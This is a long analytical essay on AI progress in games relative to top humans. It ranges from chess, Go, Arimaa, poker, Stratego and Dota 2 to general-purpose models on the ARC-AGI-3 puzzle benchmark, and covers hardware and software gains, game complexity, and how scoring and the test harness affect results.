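The jump depended on both neural networks and hardware, even though a small AlphaGo was about level with Crazy Stone. Crazy Stone used no GPUs and could not have gained the same 800 points just by adding them. The neural networks made the extra hardware useful, as Monte Carlo search had done in 2006, so the two contributions can't simply be added. Nobody seems to have run the older programs on a cluster like AlphaGo's, which would have helped to separate the effects of software and hardware. Better software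 also quickly reduced the need for hardware. The version that beat Ke Jie in 2017 ran on a single machine, as a reader of the blog Slate Star Codex pointed out.

AlphaGo arrived at about the time one would have expected from the thirty-year trend. Brundage notes that in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita projected that superhuman Go was four years away. But AlphaGo was a clear break from the plateau of the previous two or three years. It made up for the plateau and went further within about two years, a pace nobody could have predicted from the long-term trend.

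### How much comes from hardware

Grace compared gains from hardware and software in six areas, including chess, Go, factoring large numbers and physics simulations. Better algorithms contributed roughly 50–100% as much as better hardware. At that ratio, a chess program that gains 50 points a year would get 25 to 33 of them from hardware and 17 to 25 from algorithms.

Other chess figures give a rough check on the range above. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, puts the gain from each doubling of hardware at 30 to 60 points. If hardware doubles every two years, that is 15 to 30 points a year, which overlaps with the range. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other at different search depths. Each extra level added about 200 points for programs rated between 1400 and 2000, and less above that. An extra level needs about six times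 the speed, so Belle gained about 77 points per doubling in that range. Software improvements also raised ratings. On equivalent hardware, Rybka 4.1 was rated about 200 points higher than Rybka 1.1.

Go programs gained around 100 points per doubling in the tests Grace collected, but with diminishing returns. By 2014, further doublings may have added little to the strength of the best Monte Carlo programs.

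All of these estimates are noisy, and several come from matches between related programs, which tend to exaggerate gains. They do show that about half of the progress in chess came from faster computers, a fairly predictable input that a forecast could use. In Go, forecasts could use it only when programmers had a method that could take advantage of the speed.

### Is the human range narrow?

The slow improvement of chess programs is evidence in a broader dispute about how quickly AI should progress from ordinary to exceptional human ability. The blogger Scott Alexander described the dispute in a 2017 Slate Star Codex essay, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. According to Alexander, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people wrongly imagine the step from an average person to Einstein to be about as large as the step from a mouse to a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky's argument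 is that the human step is tiny when measured by neuron counts, brain structure or the amount of evolution required, so AI might take decades to reach the average person's level and then pass Einstein's almost at once.

The argument holds only if the human range is narrow and the effort of improving a program matches those biological distances. Its conclusion is false for chess. If programs had improved at a steady rate from 1957 to 2006, they would have reached an average player's rating of 1500 in about 1973 and taken another 33 years to pass the best human. The first complete program already played like a beginner, so programs spent almost no time below the human range.

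AI Impacts' studies of other tasks mostly agree. One covers English draughts (AI Impacts, 2020), and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (AI Impacts, 2020) covers a video game of war and resource management. AI Impacts also gives a figure for ImageNet, a test of recognising what is in a photograph.

| Task | Passage | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to superhuman | about 49 years |
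| Go | beginner to superhuman | over 30 years |
| English draughts | beginner to superhuman | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | beginner to high professional | about 21 years |
| ImageNet | untrained to trained human | 3 years |

ImageNet is one exception, and Brundage describes another. Programs for Atari video games were roughly level with humans only around 2014 and 2015, then mostly pulled far ahead. He also suggests that humans occupy a "fairly small band" of possible skill, because hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. Programs often pass through the range of human skill slowly, but not always. The fast cases are recent and involved neural networks and a sudden increase in effort.

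Grace disputes the link between biological distance and engineering effort. In every generation, harmful mutations make some people worse at thinking than others. This would produce wide differences in performance however hard it was to design a better brain, just as a random fault can make a machine much worse however hard the machine is to improve. Alexander accepts that this could explain why people differ, but doubts that it explains why programs took so long to cross the range of human ability when the distance from a mouse to a person still seems so much greater.

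One of his own suggestions is that the human range really is enormous. In a sample of 46 men, brain volume varied from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzee brains range from 275 to 500. The largest and smallest human brains in the sample differed almost as much as the smallest human brain and a large chimpanzee's. But Grace puts the correlation between brain size and intelligence at only about one third, so this is weak evidence.

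Alexander also considers whether brains are simply bad at chess. He compares a person playing chess to a child whose powerful computer runs only Minecraft, and who has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. If so, a weak player uses hardly any of the brain's capacity, so beginner level is close to the worst possible play and an early program can match it. This fits the 1957 starting point well. Alexander objects that driving ought to suit the brain's built-in abilities, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

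Another possibility is that programs are never simply "at human level". They may be far better than people at calculation and far worse at something else, with an average that happens to lie within the human range. Past games give this some support. Arimaa programs could out-calculate their opponents and still fall for swindles, and a person who studied Handtalk could gain nine stones against it. Alexander finds it odd that the average lands in the human range so often. A reader of his essay plausibly suggested that people only organise contests between humans and machines when both have a chance.

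I think the most useful objection to Grace's article is a commenter's point that the distance from a beginner to Carlsen includes decades of practice as well as any difference in ability. Suppose everyone trained seriously at Go and the best and worst players then differed by only ten stones. Programs improving by one stone a year would cross that range in ten years instead of more than thirty.

Grace lists reasons why other kinds of AI might improve faster than chess programs. One is that brains may use extra capacity better than chess programs do. She estimates that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 rating points in chess, although she calls each correlation behind the estimate problematic. At that rate, the 2,051 points from a beginner to Kasparov would take about seven doublings. At the 30 to 60 points per hardware doubling she gives for chess programs, the same gain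 would take 34 to 68 doublings from hardware alone.

The evidence favours Grace on board games, but it settles less about AI in general because the games in her sample are similar to each other. For a bet on programs beating top humans, the width of the whole range matters less than how fast programs gain the last few hundred points. Programs gained those points at about the same speed as before in chess, but much faster in Go and Arimaa.

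### What a steady rate would have predicted

A program that starts 500 points behind top humans and gains 50 points a year would catch up in ten years, or in about eleven if the humans gain 5 points a year. In the ten-year case, its expected score would rise gradually, from 5% at the start to 19% after five years, 36% after eight and 50% after ten. The program would therefore win occasional games years before it became the stronger player.

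Applying the chess rate of 50 points a year to Go would have given a date that was much too late. If the four-stone handicap of 2013 was worth 500 points (an illustrative figure), the gap would have closed in 2023, seven years after Lee lost in 2016.

Applying the same rate to Arimaa could have given the right date by accident. The gap was about 450 points over the matches from 2004 to 2008. At that rate it would take nine years to close, and nine years from the middle of that period is 2015, the year Sharp won. But the gap was probably growing during those matches, and someone who measured it again at the end of 2014 would have found about 218 points and expected the crossing in 2019.

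Progress in chess was steadier partly because its series takes the best of many competing programs each year, so one team's breakthrough or bad year has less effect. Arimaa depended on a handful of programmers, and in Go a company put in far more people and hardware than anyone had before. In such cases, an average of 50 points a year may consist of long pauses and large jumps. Suppose that jumps of 250 points arrive at random, once every five years on average. Closing a 500-point gap requires two jumps, so it still takes ten years on average. But the gap has a 12% chance of closing within three years, a 26% chance of closing within five, and a 9% chance of still being open after twenty. Someone betting on a date needs those probabilities as well as the average, and they are hard to estimate from a short record like Arimaa's.

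## Whether complexity keeps humans ahead

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Syed designed Arimaa to be as enjoyable as chess for people but harder for computers. His plan assumed that programs overtake top humans early in simple games and much later, if at all, in complex ones. Many people share that assumption, and programs did win at draughts before chess, and at chess before Go. But complexity can mean several things, and a game may have a lot of one kind and little of another.

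### Kinds of complexity

The simplest measure of a game's complexity is the number of positions that can arise. Chess has about 10^44, Arimaa 10^43 and Go 10^170, so by this count Arimaa is no more complex than chess.

The game tree represents all the ways in which a whole game could unfold. A rough estimate of its size is

size of the game tree ≈ b^d

where b is the branching factor, the average number of legal moves in a position, and d is the number of turns. With 35 legal moves and 80 turns, chess has a tree of about 10^123.

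Estimates of the size of a game tree depend heavily on the assumed length of a game. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) gives 10^360 for Go, which matches 250 possible moves per turn for 150 turns. Assuming 211 turns instead gives about 10^505. Arimaa's tree, at about 10^400, is larger than Go's under the first assumption and smaller under the second.

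The branching factor also depends on what counts as a move. Arimaa's 17,000 options are for a whole turn of up to four steps, which is equivalent to about 11 independent choices at each step. A Go player places a single stone per turn, with about 250 places to choose from.

Other kinds of complexity are harder to put into one number. Some games can require long plans. A program playing the video game Dota 2, for example, acts about 20,000 times in a match. Players may have hidden information, such as cards in poker or the identities of pieces in Stratego. Some games have more than two players, who can form alliances. Others run in real time, so a slow decision puts a player at a disadvantage even if it is right. In Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers before the First World War, players also negotiate in ordinary language.

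### Complexity and the date of the first win

The table gives the first year in which a program credibly beat top humans. This is often earlier than the year programs overtook them, since one match may not show who is stronger.

| Game | Options per turn or time step | Game tree | Hidden information | First credible win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 3 | 10^40 | none | 1994 |
| Othello | 10 | 10^58 | none | 1997 |
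| Chess | 35 | 10^123 | none | 1997 |
| Arimaa | 17,000 | 10^400 | none | 2015 |
| Go | 250 | 10^360 to 10^505 | none | 2016 |
| Shogi | 92 | 10^226 | none | 2017 |
| Poker (two players, no limit) | depends on bet sizes | 10^161 | cards | 2017 |
| Dota 2 | 8,000 to 80,000 | 10^78,000 | most of the map | 2019, restricted game |
| StarCraft II | 10^26 | over 10^26,000 | most of the map | none; above 99.8% of players in 2019 |
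| Stratego | 22 | 10^535 | identities of pieces | 2025 |
| Diplomacy | very many | no standard figure | private talks, secret orders | none; top 10% in 2022 |

Some of these dates need qualification. In 1994 the draughts champion Marion Tinsley drew six games with the program Chinook, then withdrew because of illness. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, programs had beaten strong professionals by 2013, but the professional association restricted public games against them. A program beat a holder of the Meijin title, one of the game's highest honours, in 2017, but that date partly reflects when such a match could take place.

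The six games without hidden information give some support to the idea that complexity delays programs. The rank correlation between the size of a game's tree and the date programs won is about 0.8, or 0.75 with the smaller figure for Go. But nearly all of this correlation comes from the difference between three small games in the 1990s and three large ones in the 2010s. Within the later group, programs won first at Arimaa, which has the largest branching factor, then at Go, and last at shogi, which has the smallest.

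Arimaa has about 70 times as many options per turn as Go, but programs beat its top players a year earlier, so the branching factor alone can't explain the order. Tree size can't explain it either, because two-player poker has a far smaller tree than Go, yet humans stayed ahead in it for a year longer. Hidden information might explain that delay, but it can't explain why humans stayed ahead in Stratego for eight years longer than in poker. The most extreme case is Dota 2, whose tree is vastly larger than Stratego's even at the low end of the range of options, yet programs beat its champions six years before they beat Stratego's. Most sequences of actions in Dota 2 barely differ in their effect, since moving a character slightly to the left rarely matters.

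Whether complexity keeps humans ahead longer also depends on when one starts counting. Programs needed about 40 years to get from the first complete chess program to Deep Blue's win, and 48 years from the first Go program to AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol. They beat top players 13 years after Arimaa's invention and only six years after Dota 2's release. The newer and apparently more complex games took less time because their programmers started with better computers and methods. A forecaster who counted the years from a game's invention would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one who looked only at calendar dates.

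### What favours people

Wu explains that a high branching factor is not enough to keep people ahead of computers, because it makes the game harder for people too. A program that could look eight turns ahead for each player in chess by trying every move could look only about three ahead in Arimaa. But a person can't examine 17,000 moves either, so the comparison depends on how well each side plays without examining them all.

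He thinks Arimaa favoured people because the board changes slowly relative to the game's branching factor. A piece moves one square at a time, so a plan made now will probably still make sense several turns later. People can also remember their assessment of one part of the board and picture the moves that tend to be good there. If every turn rearranged the whole board, none of this would help much, and the same branching factor might favour the program.

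Arimaa also requires long-term judgement. Captures are harder to force than in chess. The elephant, which no piece can push or pull, can defend any trap, so the two sides' elephants often reach a standoff. An average game has about eight captures, compared with seventeen in chess. A program that searches a few turns ahead may find nothing decisive in any line, so its choice then depends on how well its evaluation function measures small advantages.

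Wu's explanation fits what happened better than the branching factor does, because Sharp improved through better move selection and evaluation while the branching factor stayed the same. However, positions in Go also change slowly and demand long-term judgement, and several people tried the method that worked there, Monte Carlo tree search, in Arimaa without much success. Every program that won the Arimaa computer championship from 2009 onwards used a chess-like search. How hard a game is for programs therefore depends partly on which methods programmers have at the time.

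### Hidden information and poker

Hidden information changes what it means to play well. A chess player can play the best move in a position every time, but a poker player who bluffs with every weak hand is easy to beat, as is one who never bluffs. The value of a bluff therefore depends on how often the player makes it.

In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm show how this defeats ordinary search, using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player secretly chooses first. If the opponent picks each option a third of the time, every choice has an expected value of zero. A chess-style search would therefore rate always playing rock as no worse than any other strategy. But the opponent could then switch to paper and win every time.

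Programs for two-player games are usually designed to approximate a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If one player's gain is the other's loss and the players take turns in each position, someone who plays an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average. In rock-paper-scissors, this strategy is to choose at random. In a complicated game, it can also win on average because opponents make mistakes.

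In January 2017 Libratus beat four top specialists at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Brown and Sandholm (2017), its creators at Carnegie Mellon University, describe three parts. The first simplifies the game by treating similar bets and cards alike, which groups 2.4 billion possible situations in the last betting round into 1.25 million. It then plays against itself to compute an overall strategy. During a hand, the second part computes a more detailed strategy for the situation reached and checks that it fits the overall strategy. Without this check, an opponent could gain by steering play towards certain situations. The third part fills in missing branches of the overall strategy, choosing which ones based on the bets opponents actually make.

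The match lasted 120,000 hands over 20 days, with a prize pool of $200,000. Libratus won by 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets), or about 17,600 big blinds. It also beat each of the four professionals individually. This is much stronger evidence than a few games of chess would be, although poker needs more hands because luck has a larger effect on each one. The professionals could look for weaknesses throughout, but the third part of Libratus repaired some of them during the match, whereas programs in the Arimaa contest had to stay fixed.

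In a game with more than two players, an equilibrium strategy can lose. Suppose several players each choose a place on a ring, trying to be as far as possible from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but if each player picks a place from a different arrangement, they will probably not end up evenly spaced. No efficient method is known for finding an equilibrium in games with more than two players in general, and playing one may be unwise even if it is found.

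This theoretical problem mattered little in six-player poker. Pluribus, the next program by Brown and Sandholm, learned by self-play and then searched for better moves during each hand. In 2019 Carnegie Mellon University reported that Pluribus had come out ahead over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million. Five copies of Pluribus also beat Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, who each played 5,000 hands alone against them.

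Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em* gives the bot's win rate against the five professionals as 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Facebook AI, which took part in the project, reported that professionals considered the margin decisive. But the match had a twelfth as many hands as the Libratus match, so if luck had the same effect on each hand in both matches, the uncertainty in the win rate would be about three and a half times as large.

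The overall strategy for Pluribus took eight days to compute on one 64-core server and cost about $144. Moving from two players to six made the theory much harder but did not require much more computing power. Someone forecasting from the number of players would probably have expected the move to take longer than the two years it did.

### Stratego: from expert to champion

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players can see where enemy pieces are, but they learn what a piece is only when it fights. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. The methods behind Libratus have to keep track of what each player might hold, which takes too much computation when this much information is hidden.

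DeepNash, the program that Perolat and colleagues built at DeepMind, avoided the problem by not searching. It learned entirely by self-play, which can go in circles. A program may learn to beat each new version of itself until it can no longer beat the original. DeepNash's training therefore penalized it for moving too far from a reference strategy. This penalty made learning settle on a new strategy, which became the next reference. In theory, repeating these steps leads to an equilibrium, though a neural network only approximates it.

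In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, a website where some of the strongest Stratego players compete. Its rating of 1778 put it third on the all-time list, behind players rated 1876 and 1823. If Gravon's rating points are equivalent to Elo points, the leading player would be expected to score about 64% against it. DeepNash had reached expert level, but it had not beaten a champion in a match.

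Ataraxos did so in 2025. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports its match against Pim Niemeijer, who had won four world championships and been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four, for a score of 85%, which corresponds to a lead of about 301 Elo points. A rough 95% interval, based on the variation between results, is about 170 to 620 points. If the two players were equal, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games in about one match in 3,900.

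The conditions gave Niemeijer a fair chance. He played over three weeks, knew that the program would not adapt to him, and could look for weaknesses between games. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, so he had at least some financial reason to try. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against attendees of the 2025 world championship, though they may have varied a lot in strength.

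Ataraxos combines self-play with a search method that works despite the hidden pieces. One neural network proposes moves and predicts who will win, and another estimates what the opponent's pieces are. Before each move, the program samples many possible arrangements from these estimates and plays out its candidate moves in each. It then shifts its strategy towards the moves that did well, but only by a limited amount, to avoid becoming predictable. In the match this took about 1.26 seconds per move, less than people take.

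### Real-time games and the meaning of a high percentile

In Dota 2, two teams of five compete, and each player controls a hero with its own abilities. On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match. By itself this is weak evidence of superiority, since an evenly matched team would win 2–0 a quarter of the time. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also report on four days in which the program was open to the public. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Those wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, but it still won 99.0% of the rest. Only 29 teams beat it, winning 42 games between them.

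OpenAI Five played a restricted version of the game that professionals usually play, with only 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items. The 17 heroes allow about 5 million pairings of teams, compared with about 2 × 10^16 for the full set. Professionals had spent years learning the much wider game, and some of that knowledge was no longer useful. Hand-written rules handled the program's purchases, and it received its information as numbers instead of having to look around the map. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, slightly faster than a typical human visual reaction time of about 250 milliseconds.

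OpenAI Five was therefore probably the strongest player of the restricted game, but it was not tested on the full game. OpenAI later trained another version that won more than 98% of its games against the one that had beaten OG. That is a gain of at least 676 Elo points in self-play, and even if the real gain was much smaller, it would strengthen the case that the program was the best at the restricted game. It does not show how the program would have done with the other 100 heroes.

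AlphaStar played the full game of StarCraft II, but its results did not show that it could beat the best humans. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained a separate version for each of the game's three races, which have different units. They started with records of human games, and training on these alone produced a program better than 84% of players. They then set up a league of programs, some trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. The league was meant to prevent the circular learning that DeepNash also had to avoid.

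The final versions of AlphaStar played anonymously on the official server and reached ratings of 6275, 6048 and 5835, above 99.8% of ranked players. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the programs saw the map through a movable camera and could take no more than 22 actions in five seconds. A professional player approved these restrictions, so the result is better evidence about the quality of AlphaStar's decisions than a contest of speed would be.

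But AlphaStar could rank above 99.8% of players and still be far below the best humans. In a population of 100,000 players, 200 could still be better. The games were anonymous, so opponents could not study the program, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how easy it would be to exploit in repeated play. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional who had played an earlier version, said he could still spot weaknesses. AlphaStar may have been close to the best players, but a bet that required it to beat the world champion would not have paid out on this evidence.

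The same distinction applies to Cicero, a Diplomacy program Meta introduced in 2022. It used a language model to negotiate and a planning system to predict other players' moves and choose its own. In 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The need to negotiate in language therefore didn't prevent a program from playing well. But these games don't show how Cicero would have done against top players, particularly if they knew which player was the program and could agree to work against it.

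### Difficulty or neglect

A game may lack a strong program because strong play is hard to program, or because few people have tried. The table of first wins doesn't show which explanation is right for a given game, and it leaves out most games that nobody has seriously attempted. In Arimaa, neglect was clearly part of the reason the gap was wide in the years after Fotland stopped working on Bomb.

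Stratego provides evidence for both explanations. DeepMind's effort involved dozens of researchers and, by Sokota and colleagues' account, millions of dollars of computing, but it still fell short of the best players, so the game was hard for the methods of 2022. Ataraxos cost only a few thousand dollars to train. Compared with DeepMind's effort, its main training run needed about one five-hundredth of the computing budget and one thirtieth of the self-play games. Better methods explain much of this saving, because playing games faster would not reduce the number needed.

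Barrage Stratego, a variant with 8 pieces per player instead of 40, is better evidence of neglect by researchers. It has far fewer possible arrangements than classic Stratego, but no program had beaten its top players before Ataraxos did. Sokota and colleagues applied the same techniques to it and won all four 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. If complexity determined when programs overtake humans, we would expect them to have won at Barrage well before classic Stratego. Instead, Ataraxos beat top players at both games around the same time, apparently because the same researchers worked on both.

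A fast simulator seems to matter a great deal, because it lets a program play huge numbers of practice games. Sokota and colleagues wrote one for Stratego that aims for about 10 million board updates a second. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that their simulator runs Generals.io, a real-time online strategy game with hidden information, at more than 40 million frames a second on one graphics processor. They trained their program for seven days on four such processors. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18, which correspond to leads of about 180 and 100 Elo points. The 95% interval for the shorter match only just excludes equal strength, but the longer match leaves little doubt that the program was stronger.

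OpenAI had no simulator like that for Dota 2 and had to run the commercial game on large numbers of machines. The game's publisher also kept changing the rules. OpenAI switched to a new version eight days before the match with OG, which it could do only because it had found ways to adapt an existing program without retraining it from scratch. These obstacles might have made a smaller team give up, though they had little to do with how hard the game was to play.

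Prize money and popularity also affect when programs overtake top human players. The $10,000 Arimaa prize attracted programmers, but no program won it until the twelfth yearly match. Top Dota 2 players competed for a prize pool of over $35 million in 2019, and the game's fame made it an attractive target for OpenAI. But popularity also makes top humans stronger, because more people compete and the best can play full time. A less popular game may have both a weak program and weak champions, so the first serious attempt at a strong program can close the gap quickly. Generals.io may partly fit this pattern, since it has no professional scene comparable to those of Dota 2 or StarCraft.

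These influences make the effect of complexity alone hard to estimate. A useful comparison would use the same team, budget and quality of simulator on several games with equally strong champions. The closest to this is the comparison between Stratego and Barrage. A forecaster would probably learn more about a particular game from whether a team is using a fast simulator for it than from the size of its game tree.

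### Where top humans may still lead

Bridge, Magic: The Gathering, Civilization, competitive Pokémon and League of Legends are the usual candidates for games in which top humans were still ahead of specialised programs in 2025 and 2026. The evidence for a human lead is mostly that no program has won a well-known match on normal terms. The evidence was stronger in Arimaa before 2015, when humans kept beating the best programs.

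The most relevant match was in bridge. In 2022 a program called NooK, from the French company NukkAI, did better than eight world champions at playing out hands. But the event left out the bidding, in which partners exchange information about their cards, and both NooK and the champions faced programs as defenders. Top humans may therefore be ahead in the full game without being ahead in every part of it. If all four hands are visible, a bridge deal has a game tree no larger than that of draughts, so the number of ways to play the cards is unlikely to be what protects human players.

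Magic players hold hidden cards and build their decks from a pool of more than 20,000 different cards, with new ones released several times a year. A program would need to handle the rules written on each card and keep up with new releases. These are plausible reasons for a human lead, but without a serious match, nobody can tell how large the lead is or how much of it a well-funded team could remove.

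In Civilization, a long strategy game about building an empire, the built-in opponents receive extra resources at the highest difficulty levels, and experienced players still beat them. This is good evidence that people play better than those opponents, but much weaker evidence about the best program that could be built, because the publisher needs opponents that are fun to play against and run quickly on a home computer.

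Competitive Pokémon at least has ratings. In 2025 researchers reported a program, trained largely on records of human battles, that reached the top 10% of active players in older versions of the game on a popular online simulator. Like AlphaStar, it could still be far behind the top humans, and the top 10% is a much larger group than AlphaStar's top 0.2%. But a simulator and a large collection of human games already exist, so the gap could close quickly if a stronger team worked on it.

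League of Legends is the weakest evidence that complexity keeps humans ahead, because it resembles Dota 2. In both games, two teams of five heroes fight over a map that each side can only partly see. The methods OpenAI used for Dota 2 in 2019 would presumably have worked on a restricted version of League. No comparable team has published such an attempt, and the match that Elon Musk proposed for Grok would test a general-purpose model instead of a specialised program. People may well be better than any existing League program, but that could be simply because nobody has built a good one.

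## General-purpose models at unfamiliar games

The League of Legends match proposed for Grok would test a different kind of player from Libratus, DeepNash or OpenAI Five, which each practised one game on an enormous scale. A general-purpose model, usually a language model, was built for other work and may play a game with little or no practice.

Every game therefore has two gaps. The specialised gap, which the earlier comparisons measured, is the strength of top humans minus that of the best program built for that game. The general gap uses the best general-purpose model instead.

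The general gap and the specialised gap can have opposite signs, as they did in chess in August 2025. Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions, opened its Game Arena that month with a chess tournament for eight language models, which played without access to a chess program. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. Carlsen, who commented on the games, guessed that o3 was playing at a rating of about 1200 and Grok at about 800. By AI Impacts' figures, a rating of 1200 is between a beginner's and an average player's. Carlsen was rated about 2840, so the general gap was roughly +1,640 points, while the specialised gap had been negative for almost two decades. Models have improved a lot since then, so the general figure is probably out of date.

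Chess is also familiar to language models, because their training text contains a great deal of it. Testing how well a model learns a game therefore requires a game that nobody has written about.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems, released in March 2026. The foundation's own small studio made the games, a process described in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", and nothing happens until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter.

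Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows the player the basic interaction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. In one game, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. The designers also checked that random play would rarely solve a level. The limit was one success in 10,000 attempts, except on some of the easy first levels.

The foundation published 25 of the games, which contain 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026). It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test companies' models and produce official scores, and keeps the last 55 for a competition. The unpublished games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should help less.

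### What "solvable by humans" means

The foundation tested the games on nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game once, without instructions. A game was eligible only if at least two of them completed every level.

The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game can be solved by some people, though most people can't solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which testers finished 145, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

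OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had a reason to prefer a low figure, since its own model had done badly, but 48% fits the completion rate much better than the claim in Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%.

The official baseline represents better play than the average tester's, because it is the median number of actions among only the people who completed each level. Until April 2026, it was the second-best performance on each level. The foundation changed it because one lucky early choice could set a standard that even good play couldn't match.

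None of this measures top human performance in the sense used for chess or Go, because a game that nobody has played has no champions. The nearest equivalent would be people who are exceptionally quick at learning new games, and the foundation did not select its testers for that ability.

### How actions become a score

The score rewards finishing levels in few actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model needs a, then

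level score = (h / a)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. A level score can't exceed 115%, which prevents one shortcut from dominating the result. (The paper's printed formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115%.)

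Later levels count for more. The second level has twice the weight of the first, the third three times, and so on. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15 = 47%

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10/15, or 67%. The final result is the average score across all games.

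The same score can come from very different play. A model would score 30% if it finished every level with 1.8 times as many actions as the baseline, or if it matched people on levels worth 30% of the total and failed the rest.

Very low scores are easier to interpret. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human median on a level, and finishing at that limit scores 4%. A model that finished every level slowly would therefore score at least 4%, so a score below 1% means it failed to finish most levels. In a six-level game, the first level is worth 1/21 of the total. A model that finished only this level, at human efficiency, in one game out of ten would score about 0.5%.

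### From 0.5% to 62.7%

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. After the April rescoring, Opus 4.6 had the highest of the release scores, at 0.50%. A change in the rules could reverse the order because all the models were close to zero.

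Scores then rose quickly. Alberto gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for that model, which also finished five public games that no model had beaten before. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, the software that shows the model the game, passes on its actions and determines what it can remember.

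The last step was probably somewhat smaller than it appears. The foundation had time to test Opus 5 only at "high" reasoning effort, while Astra's 62.7% came from "max". Astra scored 54.8% at "high".

The scoring rule also makes progress look abrupt. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected a gap in action efficiency to remain even after models could finish the games. A model just short of understanding many games therefore scores almost nothing, and a modest improvement can gain it a lot of points. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is real, but it can't be converted into rating points per year.

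Even so, the result puts Astra ahead of the average tester. It scored 62.7% on the semi-private games, which are harder than the public ones. OpenAI estimated that the average person would score 48% on the public games, so the average on the semi-private games is presumably lower. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public games with the same type of harness. General-purpose models therefore seem to have passed the average tester within a few months of scoring close to zero.

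### Why 99.9% is not a further gain

The foundation also published a score of 99.9% for Astra on the same day. The same model played the same semi-private games, but with a different harness, the Provider Adapter.

The Standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action. The model then has only its written notes and a record of recent play, so it has to work out much of the game again each turn. According to OpenAI's account of the July tests, the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter instead keeps the private reasoning from one action to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets too long, both general features of OpenAI's programming interface.

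| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory mattered far more than reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 34 points more in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. Oddly, "none" also beat "low" by a wide margin in the Standard harness, possibly because a model with no private reasoning has to think in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

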